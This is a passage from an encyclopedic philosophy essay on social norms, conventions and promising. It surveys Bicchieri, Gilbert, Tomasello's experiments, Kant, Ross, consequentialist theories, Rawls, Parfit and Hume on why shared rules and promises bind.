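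On Cristina Bicchieri's account, people's preference for following a social norm is conditional on what they believe others do (their empirical expectations) and what they believe others think they should do (their normative expectations). Sometimes they also expect others to punish them if they don't conform. Guala, in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, explains that such a norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. One of Hume's farmers gets 3 if he refuses to help a neighbour who helps him, and 2 if he helps too. If guilt or the neighbour's reproaches would lower his payoff from refusing by more than 1, he does better to help. But if the neighbour also refuses, he has nothing to feel guilty about and still does better to refuse. Mutual help and mutual refusal are now both equilibria, so what each farmer wants to do depends on what he expects the other to do.

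This helps to explain why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many norms persist even though they are inefficient and widely unpopular. Suppose everyone in an office stays until the manager leaves at seven, and most of them hate it. Each one who hates it sees the others staying, concludes that they approve, and says nothing, which misleads the others in the same way. The norm survives because it depends on what people think others believe, and they are wrong about that. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*.

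Such a norm can also be hard to predict from what people want. Suppose one of five colleagues will leave at 5 p.m. whatever the others do, and the other four will leave only after one, two, three and four people have left, respectively. Each departure triggers the next until the office is empty. But if the colleague who was waiting for one person to leave waits for two instead, the first person leaves alone, and this small change in one colleague's preference keeps four people at work until 7 p.m.

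Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, argue that people make a norm by expressing support for it to one another, often without words, much as people make a contract by signing it. They reject the idea that norms consist of attitudes such as expectations. On their view, the office workers may keep the norm going by frowning at anyone who packs up early, whatever they privately think.

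Either account could explain why the workers stay, but neither gives them a duty to stay, since a rule that exists only because everyone has misunderstood everyone else seems a poor source of obligation.

### Walking together

Margaret Gilbert thinks that some social rules involve obligation by their nature. Her best-known example is two people walking together. Suppose Ana and Ben set off together on foot for his appointment. He can tell her to slow down if she gets so far ahead that he can't keep up, and he can demand an explanation if she turns for home without a word. A stranger who happens to be walking beside Ben at the same pace owes him no explanation for doing either.

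Lewis's definition of convention doesn't account for this difference. It describes what people do, expect and prefer, so it can explain why Ana has a reason to keep pace with Ben, and it might explain why an onlooker would think badly of her for leaving. But in *Social Convention Revisited*, Gilbert distinguishes having a reason to disapprove of someone from having the standing to rebuke them. Ben has that standing because Ana *owes* him her company. He has a right to it, which he can give up by telling her she needn't come any further.

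Gilbert traces the right to a **joint commitment**. If Ana privately decides to go for a walk, she can change her mind. But if she and Ben each openly show that they are ready to walk together, and both know this, they commit themselves *as a body* to doing so. Because they made the commitment together, neither can end it alone. So Ana needs Ben's agreement to leave, and giving up her intention doesn't free her, whereas on Harman's account it would.

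Gilbert defines a convention as a joint commitment to accept a rule as a body. People needn't have discussed the rule, and it needn't solve a coordination problem. A circle of friends can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even though none of them needs to do what the others do. A regular pattern of behavior may not be enough to make a convention. Gilbert imagines a community whose members always take tea at four without regarding this as required. When Sally invites Charles to tea at five, he is surprised but doesn't think she has done anything improper. Gilbert says these people have no convention about when to have tea.

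Gilbert doesn't claim that everything people owe each other is morally required. A joint commitment gives Ana a reason that generally outweighs her own inclinations and welfare, so the prospect of a nicer lunch doesn't excuse her from keeping it, but moral considerations can override it. If a man collapses in front of Ana, she should stop and help him even if Ben hasn't released her from the commitment. Gilbert leaves open exactly why it is rational to keep a commitment.

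Other philosophers explain acting together without making obligation part of it. Michael Bratman analyses a shared activity as individual intentions that fit together in the right way. Even then, Ana would usually have a duty to warn Ben before leaving, because he is relying on her and she encouraged him to. This explanation is simpler than Gilbert's and covers most real walks. Gilbert's is better for cases where Ben loses nothing if Ana leaves. Even if he would have enjoyed the walk just as much alone, he still seems entitled to ask why she has wandered off.

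But people's judgments about such cases may be weak evidence. Guala finds it hard to say whether Gilbert's tea-drinkers have a convention, because people ordinarily use the word too loosely. He thinks experiments are a better test of whether conventions carry obligations of their own.

### Children who break off a game

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that a sense of obligation first appears when young children do things with a partner. His review *The moral psychology of obligation* (2020) describes an experiment in which an adult proposed a game to a three-year-old, who explicitly agreed to play. Someone then tempted the child away with a more enjoyable game. Most of the children acknowledged that they were leaving, whether by asking permission, apologising, announcing that they were going, or hesitating and looking anxiously at the adult. Two-year-olds didn't do this, and neither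 did three-year-olds who had been playing with the adult without an agreement.

Other experiments tested what children do for a partner and what they demand in return. Three-year-olds who had agreed to do something together were more likely to resist a bribe to abandon their partner than children who were just playing side by side. They were also more likely to wait for a delayed partner, and to do the partner's job when the partner couldn't. They protested if a partner failed to do his part, unless he didn't know what to do. They tended to protest in general terms, such as "One must pull on the rope", rather than saying what they personally wanted. If a partner asked permission before leaving, they let him go without protest and waited longer for him to come back.

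Working together also changes how children share. Three-year-olds who are free to share their own things give away about one item in four. When two of them pulled in rewards together and one got more by luck, the lucky child made the shares equal about three-quarters of the time. This almost never happened when they hadn't worked together. Chimpanzees in a similar experiment let a partner take food just as often whether or not they had cooperated.

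Tomasello doubts that the children simply felt more sympathy for their partners. Sympathy might lead a child to give a partner more, but it wouldn't explain why she stops at an equal share, or why she says a partner *must* do his part. This is a good reason to think the children had some notion of owing. Their behaviour fits Gilbert's account well, especially the behaviour of those who asked permission to leave.

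Joint commitment may not come first. Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, describes another experiment with three-year-olds, which Tomasello helped to run. The children watched an adult assemble a bat and push a block across a table into a gutter. The adult left without interacting with them, and a puppet called Max then got the block into the gutter by tilting the table. The children told him off for doing it wrong. They had made no commitment with Max or the adult, and had taken what they saw as the rule. So by age three, children seem to pick up rules from watching as well as from agreeing. These experiments don't show that the children were right, however, and in this case Max did nothing wrong by tilting the table.

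### Nine rounds of red

Guala and Mittone (2010), in *How history and convention create norms*, tested whether adults feel bound by a pattern that began as coordination. Participants in groups of three repeatedly chose between a red button and a blue one on a computer. They couldn't communicate. If all three chose the same colour, each earned 10 tokens, exchangeable for money. Groups usually settled on a colour within a few rounds and kept to it, so by Lewis's standards they had a convention.

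In the tenth and last round, the experimenters secretly tempted one member of each group to switch colours. If she kept to the usual colour, each of the three players would get 200 tokens, but if she switched, she would get 300 and the others nothing. The others would learn afterwards what she had done, but the three would not meet again, so she had no selfish reason to conform.

Only 29% switched. The experimenters also gave the choice to people who had not played together before. The first two players chose a colour, and the third, having seen them match, decided whether to join them or take the 300 tokens. In this group, 68% took the tokens. A general dislike of harming others should have restrained both groups equally, so Guala concludes that playing together for nine rounds created an additional pressure to conform. He doubts that this was mere habit, because in a later experiment with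 four such temptations, people were about as likely to conform in the last as in the first.

The experiment shows convincingly that shared history matters, but not that people felt bound by the convention itself. After nine profitable rounds, a player may like her partners or feel grateful to them. Guala reports another experiment, by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which 22% of people chose an equal split when their partner had no say in the matter, compared with 56% when the partner had first chosen to stay in the game with them. One cooperative move had a large effect without any convention. Guala says it is still unknown whether joint commitment or something else produces the pressure.

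Przepiorka and colleagues (2022), in *How norms emerge from conventions (and change)*, came closer to measuring the feeling of obligation itself. They recorded what participants did and also asked what they thought people should do, what they believed others thought, and how far they approved of others' behaviour. Even within a short laboratory session, conventions acquired normative force and became resistant to change, especially when they gave people equal outcomes and the incentives to change were fairly small. The role of incentives suggests that the feeling of obligation is limited. It may keep people choosing red when 100 tokens are at stake, but we can't assume it would survive a much larger offer.

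### Respect for other people's commitments

Laura Valentini argues that people are right to feel bound by shared rules, because breaking a social norm fails to respect the people who support it. Her argument, which Lovett sets out and criticises, has two parts. First, people organise their lives around robust intentions, or *commitments*, and respecting them as agents includes helping them carry these out, or at least not getting in the way. Second, a social norm exists when people widely and publicly accept a rule, meaning that they believe everyone ought to follow it and are committed to everyone's doing so. A passenger who jumps a London bus queue therefore acts against something the others are committed to.

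Valentini limits the duty in several ways. The commitment must be morally permissible, so nobody has to respect a commitment to keeping castes apart. It must be authentic, which rules out commitments that people hold only because someone manipulated them. Complying must not burden the person too much, for instance by seriously conflicting with her own commitments. Even when these conditions are met, weightier duties can override this one.

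Lovett objects that other people's commitments often give us no duty at all. Suppose he and the rest of France were firmly committed to Londoners' playing rock-paper-scissors to decide who boards the bus. Londoners would have no duty to play, even though this would be a permissible way to allocate seats and some of them wouldn't mind playing. Similarly, if Lovett is committed to a friend's wearing red, she has no duty to wear it, even if she was going to wear maroon anyway. Valentini might reply that these duties exist but are very weak. Lovett answers that duties to follow norms would then be very weak too, yet an English aunt who keeps pressing her nephew about marriage wrongs him quite seriously.

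A natural reply is that the French aren't in the queue, and Valentini could count only the commitments of people who live under a rule and share its burdens. That would answer the objection about the French, and probably the one about the friend in red. But then a commitment would matter partly because of the relationship between the people involved, and not simply because a person has it. Lovett makes a similar point when he says that norms themselves often determine whose commitments count. For example, what a friend wears is her own business because people around here treat it that way.

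He also doubts that norms express the kind of commitment that deserves so much respect. Most British people never consciously chose queueing as a norm. They absorbed it as they did their language, and the children seem to have acquired their rule about the block in the same way. This objection is weaker, because people often come to care deeply about things they never chose. Someone raised in a religion may be as committed to it as a convert, and we don't respect her less for having learned it from her parents.

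Lovett proposes that following a norm is often a way of doing one's fair share of something a group already has a duty to do. Londoners together ought to share out seats fairly, and they do so by queueing. This explains why the French, who are outside this group, have no say. It also makes the norm less fundamental than the duty, which the group must have had before there was any queue.

### Expectations nobody agreed to meet

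Some philosophers argue that a reasonable expectation can bind a person who never encouraged it, agreed to it or benefited from it. Suppose a woman visits a public basketball court for the first time and learns that groups there take turns, with the winners staying on. She hasn't had a turn, so she owes nobody one in return. Yet it would seem wrong for her to walk on ahead of the waiting group and start a game of football, and she can't exempt herself by announcing that she doesn't follow the custom.

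The case for a duty is that people plan around their expectations. Those waiting have arranged their evening around getting a game, and the newcomer would waste it by ignoring the custom. If newcomers regularly did this, people would spend their time arguing or stop coming. Jeremy Bentham thought that expectation lets people form a general plan of life instead of living from one moment to the next. Everyone relies on strangers in this way somewhere, so it is also fair to ask the newcomer to be reliable in turn.

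Other people's expectations create a duty for someone only under certain conditions. The others must have good evidence for what they expect and be relying on it, not just hoping for it. She must be able to find out about their expectation before she has to act. What they expect must not involve serious wrongdoing, submission to somebody's whims, or treating some people as inferior. There must also be no wider understanding that she may do as she likes. A waiter may have noticed that customers always order the fish, and may even have told the kitchen to start cooking it, but diners have no duty to order it, because everyone knows they can choose what they like.

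An expectation can also fail to create a duty because it is too hard to cancel. If a man sets his watch by a neighbour who passes his gate at three every afternoon, she doesn't have to keep walking past at three, even if she knows about the watch. She would have no easy way to warn him whenever she wanted to stay in, whereas Ana could have telephoned Ben.

Sceptics can reply that the duty comes from a general rule against harming people, and that expectations only affect what is harmful. Lovett thinks tipping is a counterexample. Diners in New York ought to tip about 20%, even at expensive restaurants where the waiters earn more than they do, while diners in Tokyo needn't tip at all. A duty to relieve poverty doesn't explain this. A sceptic could still say that the New York waiter took the job expecting tips, so a diner who doesn't tip deprives her of pay for her work. That is plausible,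 but it comes close to conceding that the expectation creates the duty, since the tip counts as part of her pay only because people expect diners to leave it.

### Resentment and shared rules

If the newcomer takes over the court without knowing about the custom, the others may be annoyed, but they shouldn't resent her. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made resentment central to the study of responsibility, which he understood as a reaction to the ill will or disregard that people show one another. Van Schoelandt (2018), in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that resentment is fitting only when the demand behind it is justified and people can reasonably expect one another to recognise that demand.

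Van Schoelandt thinks that social norms can meet the requirement of recognition much better than moral principles that supposedly hold whatever anyone does. Reasonable people disagree about abstract principles even after thinking hard, but they can usually tell what their neighbours demand. He cites Bicchieri's observation that standards of fairness depend on local practice. Americans generally accept "first come, first served" for college places but not for kidneys, so an American patient who loses a kidney to someone further down the list has no complaint on that ground alone.

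Rapid change in norms makes this harder. Van Schoelandt discusses a philosopher who drew fierce criticism partly because her article mentioned a trans woman's former name in parentheses. He thinks it very plausible that she supported the people the new norm protects and hadn't realised that it covered such a mention. On his view, anyone who resented her and then learned this would have to give up their resentment, though they could still ask her to change the text.

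Van Schoelandt argues that this doesn't let a murderer escape resentment by not recognising the rule against murder, because almost every murderer does know the rule, or should. The exceptions involve things like severe mental illness or intense indoctrination, which do make resentment less fitting. This argument is harder to apply to a slave-owner whose whole society approves of slavery. If he couldn't reasonably have known better, his slaves' resentment would not be fitting, which is difficult to accept. Van Schoelandt can say that moderate reflection would have shown the owner his mistake, but then the owner should have recognised a moral demand that his society's norms didn't contain.

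### The bully in the lunch queue

Suppose a bully expects younger children to let him go to the front of the lunch queue, and they have always done so for the past year. His expectation is well founded, everybody knows about it, and he relies on it by arriving late. If shared expectations create duties, the children seem to have a duty to let him through.

Most of the theories can avoid this. Valentini would say that his commitment to going first is impermissible. Van Schoelandt would say that his demand is unjustified, so he isn't entitled to resent a child who refuses to step aside. Those who base duties on reasonable expectations rule out any duty to submit to another person's whims. Bicchieri can accept that the school has a norm, because a norm can exist without anyone having a duty to follow it. Gilbert can say that children who step aside out of fear haven't jointly accepted any rule.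 If they had, she would have to say that they owed him his place, but not that morality required them to give it to him.

All the replies except Bicchieri's and Gilbert's depend on moral standards that the expectation itself doesn't supply. Expectations still help determine what people owe each other, although critics may conclude that those standards alone do so. The same standards permit both queuing in London and boarding the bus by being quick, as Lovett says people do in Rome. They forbid bullying in either city, but only the local norm determines whether a passenger may slip in ahead of someone who arrived first. An expectation can therefore determine whether an act is permissible or wrong, provided that the expectation is itself morally acceptable.

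Unfair expectations are harder to dismiss when decent people have relied on them. In a village where the youngest daughter always stays home to look after her parents, a couple may have saved nothing for care. The expectation is unfair because it puts her brothers' lives ahead of hers, so it gives her no duty to stay. But if she left overnight without telling anyone, her parents could be in real danger, and they could fairly complain. She probably owes them notice, and perhaps some help in making other arrangements, and her brothers owe at least as much. The bully also relied on an expectation, but he isn't owed even a warning, because he created it by frightening people.

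## Rival theories: fixed duties and best outcomes

The bully's expectation creates no duty because it conflicts with moral standards that don't come from anyone's expectations. Defenders of fixed duties think these standards hold everywhere, whatever people expect of one another. Consequentialists think the only ultimate standard is how good the results are. Both can agree that conventions affect what Ana and the driver should do, but they deny that a convention is what makes it wrong to let Ben down or hit the pedestrian.

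### Kant's universal law

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a person should act only on a principle, or maxim, that she could also will to be a universal law. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't get a loan by making one. Kant's objection is that the man makes an exception of himself, because his plan works only if other people don't do the same. The objection doesn't depend on his lie damaging credit, which one lie would hardly do.

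Ana meant what she said to Ben, so her maxim is different. It might be "I'll say I'm coming, and go elsewhere if something slightly better turns up." This maxim fails the test too, because if everyone acted on it, "I'll come" would reassure nobody, and Ana couldn't have reassured Ben by saying it.

The result of the test depends on how we describe the maxim. Everyone could act on "I'll let a friend down when a classmate I haven't seen for nine years is in town on a Tuesday" without noticeably harming the practice of promising. Kantians reply that the maxim must be the principle Ana really acts on, and that she would have gone to lunch just as readily on a Wednesday. Innocent plans can also fail the test. Someone who shops on Monday mornings because the shops are empty then couldn't carry out her plan if everyone adopted it, yet she does nothing wrong.

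The driver's duty to brake for a pedestrian is harder to explain with Kant's universal law test. A world in which drivers never brake for pedestrians is possible, and drivers in it would still save a few seconds by not braking. Kant also required that a person be able to *will* such a world, and a driver who sometimes has to cross the road could hardly do that. But this seems the wrong explanation, since the duty to brake would be just as strong for a driver who never walked anywhere. Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means does better, because a driver who doesn't brake treats the pedestrian's life as worth less than a few seconds of his own time. The universal law test works best on promises, which depend on a shared practice that could collapse, but conventionalists can explain promises too.

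Kant's view of exceptions is also hard to accept. Ross (1930) says in *The Right and the Good* that Kant held that the duty to relieve distress never overrides duties such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth. On that view, Ana mustn't stop to help a man who collapses in front of her if stopping would make her miss Ben's appointment.

### Ross's list of duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several kinds of duty, none of which can be reduced to the others. An act is a *prima facie duty* if some feature of it, such as the fact that it keeps a promise, would make it a duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. Whether a person actually ought to do it depends on everything about the act. Ross's provisional list includes keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good to others,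 improving oneself and not injuring others.

The duty to keep promises applies to Ana even if she never used the word "promise". Ross thought a person makes an implicit promise whenever she intentionally leads someone else to expect that they can count on her. He thought that even someone who starts a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. The duty not to injure people applies to the driver. Ross considered it stricter than the duty to help, since we don't generally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give to another.

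If Ana meets the collapsed man, her duty to help him outweighs her duty to Ben, but the duty to Ben doesn't disappear. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel some compunction and make it up to the other person. So Ana should call Ben, and perhaps go with him next time.

Ross gave no formula for weighing duties against one another. He thought the general principles were self-evident to a mature mind, like the axioms of mathematics, but that a verdict about a particular act is never more than a probable opinion. Critics complain that this gives people no guidance when duties conflict. Ross answered that his consequentialist opponents have the same problem if they value both knowledge and pleasure, because they too have to judge which matters more in a given case.

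Ross's appeal to self-evidence is less convincing. He admitted that he couldn't prove promises are binding to a reader who didn't already see that they are. He took the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, and described them as the product of many generations of reflection. But Hume would have expected people raised under useful rules to find those rules obvious, and people raised under cruel rules may find them obvious too. A slave-owner might have been sure that runaways should go back to their owners. Ross could say that this conviction wouldn't survive comparison with the duty not to injure people. He is probably right, but that means a conviction needs more support than the fact that it seems evident.

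### Judging each act by its results

MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* (2009) defines act consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Act utilitarianism is the version that measures consequences by people's total welfare.

Act consequentialism is much simpler than Ross's list, and it usually gives the right answer in both examples. A few seconds' delay is trivial compared with a death. Ana would enjoy lunch slightly more, but Ben would have to face something he dreads on his own. The theory doesn't require anyone to have agreed to anything, and it counts a powerless stranger's pain as much as anyone else's. Act consequentialists can also criticise a convention such as "vehicles always go first" if waiting burdens pedestrians more than giving way would burden drivers, and they can accept Monti's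 point that conventions change which acts are dangerous.

Ross objected that act consequentialism takes promises too lightly. Suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, while another act would produce 1,001 for someone else, all else being equal. An act consequentialist must say we should break the promise. Ross thought that only a much larger difference would justify this, even if the same person would receive both benefits. If Ana mended Ben's roof that afternoon, doing him 1,001 units of good, instead of going with him as she had promised, which would have done him 1,000, he could still complain that she had said she would be there.

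Consequentialists replied that other things are never equal, because keeping promises strengthens trust and breaking them weakens it. Suppose that keeping this promise adds 20 units of good by strengthening trust, and breaking it takes away 30. Keeping it then produces 1,020 units in total and breaking it 971. But Ross could raise the immediate benefit of breaking the promise from 1,001 to 1,051. Breaking it would then produce 1,021 units after the loss of trust, so the act consequentialist must again favour breaking it for the sake of one unit.

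Ross also suspected that his opponents exaggerated the effect of a single broken promise. He imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom had made the other a promise he could still keep. Keeping or breaking it would not affect anyone's future trust, but Ross thought the man would still have a duty to keep it.

An act consequentialist can say that taking promises seriously is such a useful habit that we feel bound by them even when keeping them does no good. This may explain our reaction to the dying men without showing that the reaction is correct. Ross answered that, on reflection, he found it self-evident that promises have a claim on us, but not that only results matter.

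Consequentialists can also respond by counting a broken promise as a bad result in itself. But then Ana should break her promise to Ben if this would prevent two strangers from breaking equally serious promises to their friends. Ben could fairly object that her promise was to him. Ross thought consequentialists miss this personal character of duty because they treat other people only as possible beneficiaries.

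Making promises raises a related difficulty. If promises are valuable because they reassure people, utilitarians seem to have a duty to make one whenever the reassurance would do the most good. *A plethora of promises — or none at all* argues that this makes apparently optional promises obligatory. But most people would say that Ana could have kept quiet about Ben's appointment without doing anything wrong.

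### Could perfect utilitarians trust each other?

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that acting on act utilitarianism would probably have worse results than following ordinary moral rules, even if nobody made mistakes. Suppose Ana and Ben are perfectly rational and well-informed act utilitarians, and each knows this about the other.

1. Ana will go to the appointment only if going has the best results.
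2. Going has the best results only if Ben expects her. Otherwise he will ask his sister to come, and Ana can do more good elsewhere.
3. Ben will expect her only if he believes that she will find it best to go, which depends on whether she thinks he expects her.
4. Her saying "I'll come" doesn't help, because he has no reason to believe it unless he already has reason to think that she keeps her word.

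Each therefore has no reason to act without knowing what the other will do. Hodgson made the same argument about telling the truth. A speaker has reason to tell the truth only if the listener will believe her, and the listener has reason to believe her only if she has reason to tell the truth. If Hodgson was right, perfect utilitarians would lose the benefits of both practices.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, replied that there is only one way for a statement to be true and many ways for it to be false. If a visitor asks when the bus leaves, the right time will help him if he believes it, but a wrong time probably won't help him either way. So the speaker has some reason to be truthful, and the visitor can work this out. As MIT OpenCourseWare points out, this argument doesn't work for questions with only two answers. Someone who asks whether there is a late train and expects a lie can learn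 as much from a false answer as a trusting person can from a true one.

Lewis (1972), in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness*, gave a more general reply, arguing that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians know only what he told us about them. Suppose that two people in separate rooms must each press a red or a green button, and the result is good only if they press the same one. If one of them sends the message "I pressed red", the other should obviously press red too. Utilitarians can know, as everyone else does, that people in such situations generally tell the truth. Once they know this, telling the truth has the best results. Lewis was in effect applying his own theory of convention.

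In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects that this assumes the practice that Hodgson had questioned. She argues that a real refutation would have to show that utilitarian reasoning alone could establish truth-telling among people with no earlier expectations.

Piper is right that Lewis doesn't show this, but Lewis may not need to. Drivers' desire to avoid a crash doesn't determine which side of the road they use either, and chance can settle that. If people's statements happen to have been true slightly more than half the time, listeners do better by believing them, which gives speakers a reason to be truthful more often. Skyrms's simulated populations developed simple signals in a similar way. Perfect utilitarians could therefore rely on each other's word, but only with the help of a convention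 that their principle doesn't determine.

Promises are harder for act utilitarians to account for. Singer suggested that a perfect utilitarian's promise would be a kind of prediction that she will probably do the act, because she now thinks it will be best given what the listener will expect. But Ben could then count on Ana only until something slightly better came up, and he wanted her promise to hold even then. Ana could make herself more reliable by forming a habit of keeping promises even when breaking them would do slightly more good. Hodgson replied that she would then have partly given up act utilitarianism.

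Even so, act utilitarianism might be true but a bad theory to live by. MIT OpenCourseWare draws a comparison with loving parents, who sometimes give their own child a small benefit instead of giving a stranger a much larger one, though the world would be worse without parental love. An act utilitarian can likewise recommend the habit of keeping promises while admitting that it sometimes leads people to act wrongly. This is consistent, but it implies that Ana may be right to be someone who keeps her word and wrong to keep it this afternoon. Gauthier faced the same problem when he argued that self-interested people should become cooperators.

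### Justifying a practice and justifying a move

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) tried to avoid this problem by distinguishing two questions. If a boy asks why a certain man is in jail, his father may answer that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father may say that it protects good people from bad ones. The judge considers what the man did, and the legislator considers what good the law will do. Similarly, the practice of promising may be justified by its results, but someone who has promised "is bound because he promised". George Berkeley made a similar distinction in 1712, when he wrote that rules should aim at the good of mankind, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*).

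Rawls thought that people use promises to give up the freedom to do whatever seems best later, so that others can plan. He compared promising to baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time hasn't understood the game, although he may argue for changing the rules. Promising requires a practice of promising, just as striking out requires a game of baseball. So the rule about keeping promises can't summarize people's experience that keeping them usually worked out well, because without the practice there would have been no promises to keep.

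The practice does allow excuses. Rawls accepted that extremely severe consequences might be one, but a gain of one unit would not be. He also discussed a son who makes his dying father a promise that nobody else knows about. The son might ask whether the practice *should* allow people to break secret promises when that would be best. He would have good reason to say no, because if it did, a dying man could never get the assurance he wants.

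But Ana may understand promising perfectly and still ask why she should do what it requires today. A batter can't get a fourth strike by arguing for it, but he can walk off the field. Rawls shows that "it was best on the whole" is no defence within the practice, but not that someone who cares only about results has any reason to stay within it when leaving would do more good.

His argument also applies much better to Ana than to the driver. Rawls thought practices define relatively few of the actions morality is concerned with. Running someone over, unlike striking out in baseball, is possible without any rules.

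### Rule consequentialism and Hume

Rule consequentialists cover both cases by judging acts by rules, and rules by their results. Hooker (2000), in *Ideal Code, Real World*, holds that rules are justified if the expected value of people generally internalizing them is at least as great as for any alternative. According to *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, his best code includes the ordinary prohibitions on lying, stealing, killing and harming, with an overriding requirement to prevent disasters. On this view, the driver must brake because such a code does more good than one that lets each driver decide whether a delay is worth it.

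One objection is that if we add an exception whenever breaking a rule would do more good, the theory turns back into act consequentialism. In a passage that Nieswandt quotes, Hooker replies that trust would break down if people knew that everyone was following the single rule "Maximize the good", and that training people to be perfectly impartial would take enormous effort. This is a good reply because a rule with unlimited exceptions would have worse results if everyone accepted it. It is less convincing against a single person who can do more good by making one secret exception. She is rather like Hume's sensible knave, except that she wants to benefit other people.

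Rawls said his account of promising agreed with Hume's, and the two have a lot in common. Hume too defended returning a fortune to a miser by pointing to the benefits of the whole scheme. But Hume was explaining rules that people actually follow, from which he thought everyone gains. Hooker's code consists of the rules it would be best for people to internalize, even if no society has them, and it could leave some people worse off if others gained enough. In a town where vehicles always go first, Hume could explain why pedestrians come to think they ought to wait, while Hooker could say the town has the wrong rule. Hume and Hooker are closer on promises, because the best code would presumably tell people to honour whatever words their neighbours reasonably rely on.

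| Theory | What is wrong with the act | Could the duty have been different? | Who is covered | What licenses an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention (Hume) | It breaks a rule that serves common interests | Yes, if another rule had taken hold | People able to cooperate or resist | The rule itself |
| Tacit agreement (Harman) | It conflicts with intentions the agent shares with others | Yes | Those the agreement protects | Stronger reasons the agent accepts |
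| Contractarianism | Self-interested bargainers would forbid it | Yes, if their interests differed | Mainly those with something to offer | Terms they would accept |
| Contractualism | Nobody could justify it to everyone affected | Only in details that practice settles | Anyone to whom we owe a justification | A stronger complaint on the other side |
| Joint commitment | It breaks a commitment made together | Yes, if they had committed to something else | The parties | Release by the others, or a weightier moral reason |
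| Universal law (Kant) | The agent couldn't will that everyone act on her maxim | No | All rational beings | Nothing, for duties such as promise-keeping |
| Prima facie duties | It breaks a promise or injures someone without a weightier reason | No, though people can promise in different ways | Anyone we can help or harm | A more pressing duty |
| Act consequentialism | Another act would have had better results | Yes, if the results differed | Everyone whose welfare is affected | Any better result, however slight |
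| Rule consequentialism | The best rules forbid it | Yes, if other rules were best | Everyone whose welfare the rules affect | Exceptions in the best rules |

### Where the theories meet and where they part

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of Kant's theory, Scanlon's contractualism and rule consequentialism all support the same principles. Instead of testing individual maxims, as Kant did, he asked which principles everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. This avoids the problems that the Tuesday lunch and Monday shopping examples raise for Kant's test.

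Everyone has an impartial reason to choose the principles that would make things go best. Some people would do better under other principles, as an impatient driver might under "vehicles always go first". But Parfit argued that such personal reasons are never strong enough to make choosing the best principles irrational. He thought that somebody would have both personal and impartial reasons to object to any significantly worse set of principles, and so couldn't rationally choose it. The only principles that everyone could rationally choose are therefore those that rule consequentialists favour. Parfit added that these principles also meet Scanlon's test, because nobody could reasonably reject them.

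Parfit's argument requires that even people who would lose a great deal under the best principles could rationally choose them. He thought that someone could rationally give up her life to save several strangers, though she could also rationally refuse. If her reasons for saving herself were decisive, not everyone could rationally choose the best principles, and the argument would fail. The agreement with Scanlon also depends on letting people combine their complaints, as Parfit recommended in the case of Blue. Otherwise Scanlon's test would favour Blue, while rule consequentialists would favour the million others.

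Hooker (2026) also looks for connections of this kind in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, which considers arguments for rule-consequentialism from contractualism and from the idea that morality is a social practice with a consequentialist purpose. But Parfit's agreement doesn't include act consequentialism, which judges acts without going through rules, or Harman's relativism, in which duties depend on intentions people actually have.

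In the ordinary versions of our examples, all the rival theories imply that Ana should go and the driver should brake. They differ when the details change. If Ben would never find out why Ana stayed away, and lunch would do slightly more good overall, act consequentialists would tell her to go to lunch, while Ross and Hooker would tell her to keep her word.

The theories disagree more seriously about Kamm's ambulance driver. If braking for the pedestrian would kill the five patients on board and nothing else is at stake, an act consequentialist must say he should drive on. Ross would probably tell him to brake, because Ross thought the duty not to kill was stricter than the duty to save. Hooker's answer depends on whether five deaths count as a disaster, and *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* examines whether that word is too vague to settle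 such cases.

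## Why a promise binds

Nearly all the theories discussed so far agree that Ana should go with Ben, but they disagree about why telling him she would binds her. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) describes two main answers. On the **practice view of promising**, a promise binds because there is a social practice of promising, with rules about what counts as a promise and what the promiser must do. On the **expectation view of promising**, a promise binds because it gives another person an assurance, whether or not such a practice exists, so breaking it is a direct wrong to the person who was counting on it.

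Both views try to explain how someone can create a duty just by speaking. Cohon (2006) points out in *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind* that a woman alone in her office can't create a duty to touch her ear by announcing that she hereby obliges herself to do it. But she can come to owe someone $10 by saying "I promise to pay you $10." Her duty to pay seems to come from her words alone, whereas a duty to pay for damaged property would come from the damage.

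### Hume's two propositions

Hume argued that without a convention of promising, nobody could understand a promise, and that even if they could, it would create no duty.

To defend the first claim, Hume looked for a state of mind that the words "I promise" might express. It can't be a resolution, because resolving to do something never creates a duty by itself. It can't be a desire, because people promise to do things they openly dread. It can't be willing the action either, because the will affects only present actions and a promise concerns the future. That leaves willing the *obligation*, which Hume thought was absurd. On his theory, we have a duty to do something when failing to do it arouses a certain kind of displeasure, so a new duty requires a new feeling. People can no more produce such feelings at will than they can change "the motions of the heavens".

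The second claim rests on Hume's view that every natural duty has a natural motive behind it, as the duty to look after one's children does. But he believed that people who saw no duty to keep promises would have no inclination to keep them.

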